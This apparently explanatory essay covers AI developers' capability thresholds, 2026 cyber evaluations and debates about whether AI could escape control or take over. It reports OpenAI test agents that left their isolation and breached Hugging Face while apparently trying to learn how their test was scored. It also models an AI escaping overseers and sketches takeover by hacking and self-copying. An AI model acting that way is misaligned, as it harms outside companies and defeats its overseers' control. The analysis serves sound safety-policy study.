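Leading developers already base their safety rules on what a harmful task requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which *CB Threat Models* summarises, and CB-2.

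| Developer | Area | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known weapons | CB-2: can stand in for world-leading specialists in developing new weapons |
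| OpenAI | Cyber attacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
| OpenAI | AI research | High: helps as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a good mid-career engineer | Critical: fully automates AI research |

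At the High level, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and the 2025 framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The company can apply these rules without knowing how capable AI could eventually become.

Measuring how much risk a model adds requires a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. If it used last year's model as the baseline instead, each new model might add only a little, and the total help could grow past the risk threshold without any single model adding enough to cross it.

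The cyber levels become harder to reach as defences improve, because they refer to well-defended targets. If defenders use a new model to repair their software, attacks that once worked against these targets may stop working, and the same model could then fall below the Critical level. OpenAI's measure of how much a model helps novices in biology does not shift with better defences in this way, because it uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline.

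Small changes of wording can also move a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In version 3.3 of the policy, the test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved a team of experts a year of work might have met the old description without being able to replace the best specialist in the field. *CB Threat Models* says that Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1 and that it saves even experts substantial time.

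Persuasion has no such threshold. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. AI has since been more persuasive than champion debaters by text, though the effect mostly faded within months.

### Cyber attacks in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether AI can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the entire network, and the institute estimates it would take people 20 hours. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Claude Mythos completed the attack in six out of ten attempts. It also reports that Mythos was the first leading model to complete a simulated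 attack on an industrial control system.

A 60% chance of finishing 32 steps implies a success rate of about 98.4% on each, if every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attack. Under the same assumptions, if a defender watching the network reduced the rate per step to 95%, the whole attack would succeed 19% of the time. At 90%, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute said Mythos Preview could carry out such attacks on "vulnerable networks" when people directed it to and gave it access. The results are good evidence that AI is capable enough to attack a weakly defended company, but much weaker evidence that it could succeed against an alert opponent with a large security team.

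In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack didn't require a plan lasting years or more ability than skilled human hackers have. Even so, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

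On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, set up monitors to check its reasoning for signs of dangerous actions, and paused any work with it that did not meet the new security rules. In September, the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and released it, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities.

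### Whether AI could win by planning

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that long-range strategy, which people often imagine an AI would use to take over, is one of the areas where extra intelligence would help least. They accept that AI could become far better than people at many kinds of work, including programming and hacking.

Barak and Edelman's argument starts from how long it takes to judge a piece of work. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can be sure about a company's ten-year strategy until much of that time has passed. As in weather forecasting, small unknowns grow over time. Other people also react in unexpected ways, and eventually the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to have a large advantage over a human one,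 but an AI chief executive to have little or none.

Barak and Edelman support this with the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored only about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, its leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

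People competing against an AI system would also have AI. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The firm with the human chief executive can use AI for every job whose results someone can quickly check. It gives up only strategies too complicated for the AI to explain, which a board would be unlikely to trust anyway. A hostile AI with long-term plans would need a large advantage over this kind of partnership, and Barak and Edelman doubt it would have one.

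They also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one 50-step plan in 200 succeeds and earns a reward, so the system seldom learns what works. Developers have made more progress on this than the essay suggested. The best models can now do tasks that take people about a working week, though a campaign to take over a country would take much longer.

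Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to the essay, including that charisma and luck could lower chief executives' average score even if intelligence helped at every level, as luck can for top earners. The scores also cover only the human range.

Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that long-term results are not all chaotic. Technology has kept improving and economies have kept growing for a very long time, so a planner can aim to have more resources in ten years without forecasting the events along the way. Barak and Edelman's side replied that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of the future. If so, people can follow the rule too, though a rule such as "acquire more resources" may be much easier to state than to carry out well.

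An AI system with no advantage at complicated long-range plans might also avoid them. One reader suggested that it would instead use short, simple plans where it was stronger, such as breaking into computers and running copies of itself on them. A small advantage becomes decisive if the system can use it often enough. The table assumes that an AI system has a 52% chance of winning each short contest, that the contests are independent, and that they all count equally.

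| Number of contests | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | More than 99.99% |

If one side is only slightly weaker, each contest is almost a coin toss, but that side has practically no chance of winning most of ten thousand independent contests. Speed lets an AI system enter more contests in a year, and running hundreds of millions of copies would let it enter many at once. However, real contests are seldom independent. People who lose the first few may change their methods or switch off the computers.

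The 52% also has to hold against people who are using AI, so this reply does not answer Barak and Edelman's point about AI-assisted opponents. Readers disagreed about which side that would favour. People with AI advisers might win allies more easily than an AI system acting alone, because others would trust them more. But their AI tools might not reliably do what they wanted. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, thought that coordination and the threat of retaliation could stop a hostile AI as long as it was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries.

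Barak and Edelman conclude that developers should build powerful systems restricted to short tasks. They think such systems would provide most of the benefits of AI without long-term goals such as taking over the world. The Hugging Face breach suggests that this restriction would not prevent every attack, since the agents attacked an outside company during a short task. The restriction might still make a sustained campaign less likely.

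### Four combinations of maximum and requirement

Society has three main ways to stop people from doing harm, which Barak and Edelman call prevention, deterrence and alignment. A lock prevents burglary, prison deters it, and a good upbringing makes most people unwilling to try it. For AI, alignment means training a system to have the goals its developers or users intend. Which of these can work depends on how capable AI becomes and how much capability the harm requires.

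| Maximum ability | Ability that serious harm requires | When danger arrives | Safeguards that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the best people | Low | When AI can do a trained specialist's work, which for some attacks it already can | Prevention: limits on access, monitoring and better-protected targets |
| Near the best people | High | Late or never, unless speed and numbers make up for ability or people hand over control | Prevention and deterrence, with AI helping the defenders |
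| Far above people | Low | As early as if the maximum were near human ability | Prevention at first, but a more able system may find ways round it |
| Far above people | High | When AI gets well ahead of people who are using other AI | Alignment, or an agreement not to build such a system |

When serious harm requires little ability, the danger begins at the same time however intelligent AI could eventually become. A developer deciding whether its model should answer a novice's questions about pathogens can therefore ignore the dispute over superintelligence. The maximum does affect how long precautions will keep working. If AI can become far more intelligent than people, a monitoring system that catches every dangerous act this year may miss some next year.

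When serious harm requires great ability, the risk can depend on how intelligent AI could ever become. Years without a disaster would be little evidence either way, because AI might never reach the required ability or might not have reached it yet. If AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates, it could reach that level with little warning.

More than one row applies to the real world at once, because helping a novice and overthrowing a government require different amounts of ability. A country could have good defences against one and none against the other.

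### Resilience or alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, the ability to cope with events that nobody foresaw. They favour defences at the point where an attack lands. For example, someone trying to trick employees into revealing their passwords can use AI to write an ordinary-looking email. The AI's developer cannot easily prevent this, because people also use AI to write ordinary emails. Email filters, browser warnings about fake websites, and staff training protect employees whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

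Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without relying on the systems to have good intentions. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor what it does, and give it access only to what it needs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say such control does not seem especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds a better successor.

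The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human ability, because it allows time to find something better. But it expects ordinary defences to fail against a far more capable adversary. To explain why, it borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which no defence will stop, and everyone else, for whom a good password is enough. Organisations that face opponents like Mossad worry a great deal about their own staff's loyalty, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

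More AI on the defending side would not help if that AI were misaligned too. The AI Futures Project imagines China and the United States using misaligned systems to guard against each other, and the two systems making a deal. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes a country more resilient. A government that suddenly needs to block money from reaching terrorists can do so more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

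The comparison with Mossad is weak because Mossad has agents, money and a state behind it, while an AI system on a company's computer starts with none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such outside limits to hold. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could overcome many of them, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Their factual disagreement is therefore about whether AI will become capable enough to get around the restraints people place on it.

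Elo's formula gives a rough way to picture this. Let L be the AI system's lead over its overseers in rating points, and H the handicap that passwords, monitoring and lack of money impose on it. Its chance of escaping control in one attempt is then

`1 / (1 + 10^((H − L)/400))`

If the handicap is worth 800 points, a system with a lead of 400 succeeds 9% of the time, one with a lead of 800 succeeds half the time, and one with a lead of 1,200 succeeds 91% of the time. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the handicap to stay larger than the lead, partly because defenders will have better AI tools. The AI Futures Project expects the lead to grow until the handicap hardly matters.

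Nobody has measured either quantity, but the formula shows how large a margin the overseers need. A system with a 9% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But overseers who caught the first attempt would tighten security or shut the system down, so the attempts would not be independent. Researchers could partly test the two views by having strong models attack systems that weaker models guard, and recording how quickly the attackers' success rate rises as their lead over the guards grows.

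The two sides also disagree about how to act before such evidence exists. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this reasoning to that of some people in early March 2020, who thought a pandemic unlikely because forecasts of one depended on unproven assumptions. It argues that people should act on their best estimate instead of treating uncertainty as a sign of safety. Both sides still support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, and rules for reporting accidents.

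### Expecting AGI and expecting superintelligence

Other policies also require less agreement about the future than the dispute suggests. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz separates people who expect AGI from those who also expect superintelligence. In his account, people who expect only AGI think that AI will be able to do most digital work, but that bottlenecks and limits on the value of intelligence will keep daily life recognisable. Mowshowitz expects both, and thinks the AGI-only position is wrong but reasonable.

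He argues that even people who don't expect superintelligence should see serious dangers, including cyber attacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. In his view, these dangers justify more safety testing, outside audits, legal liability, alignment research and preparation for international agreements. He thinks only people who expect superintelligence have reason to go further and accept large sacrifices, such as those required by an international pause in developing the most capable AI.

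Mowshowitz also warns against confusing superintelligence with unlimited power. An AI system might persuade and predict far better than any person without being able to persuade everyone or predict everything. He usually avoids arguing from exotic inventions, because critics use them to dismiss the whole case. He thinks a system that combined every human skill, worked much faster than people and ran as many copies would be dangerous enough without any ability that people lack. If he is right, AI could be dangerous even if its ability on each task could never go far beyond human level.

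Mowshowitz's list of easy measures is less neutral than he suggests. It includes stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, which the AI Futures Project counts as a real attempt at nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation because they think it concentrates the market in fewer hands and makes society less resilient. Someone could share Mowshowitz's expectations about AGI and still oppose stricter enforcement.

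A pause would also delay harms that don't require superintelligence, such as a novice getting help from AI with a pathogen. But as long as its safeguards hold, a developer can block that help without giving up the medical research and other work a better model could do. The case for pausing despite losing that work is therefore much stronger if AI could become so capable that no narrower safeguard would hold.
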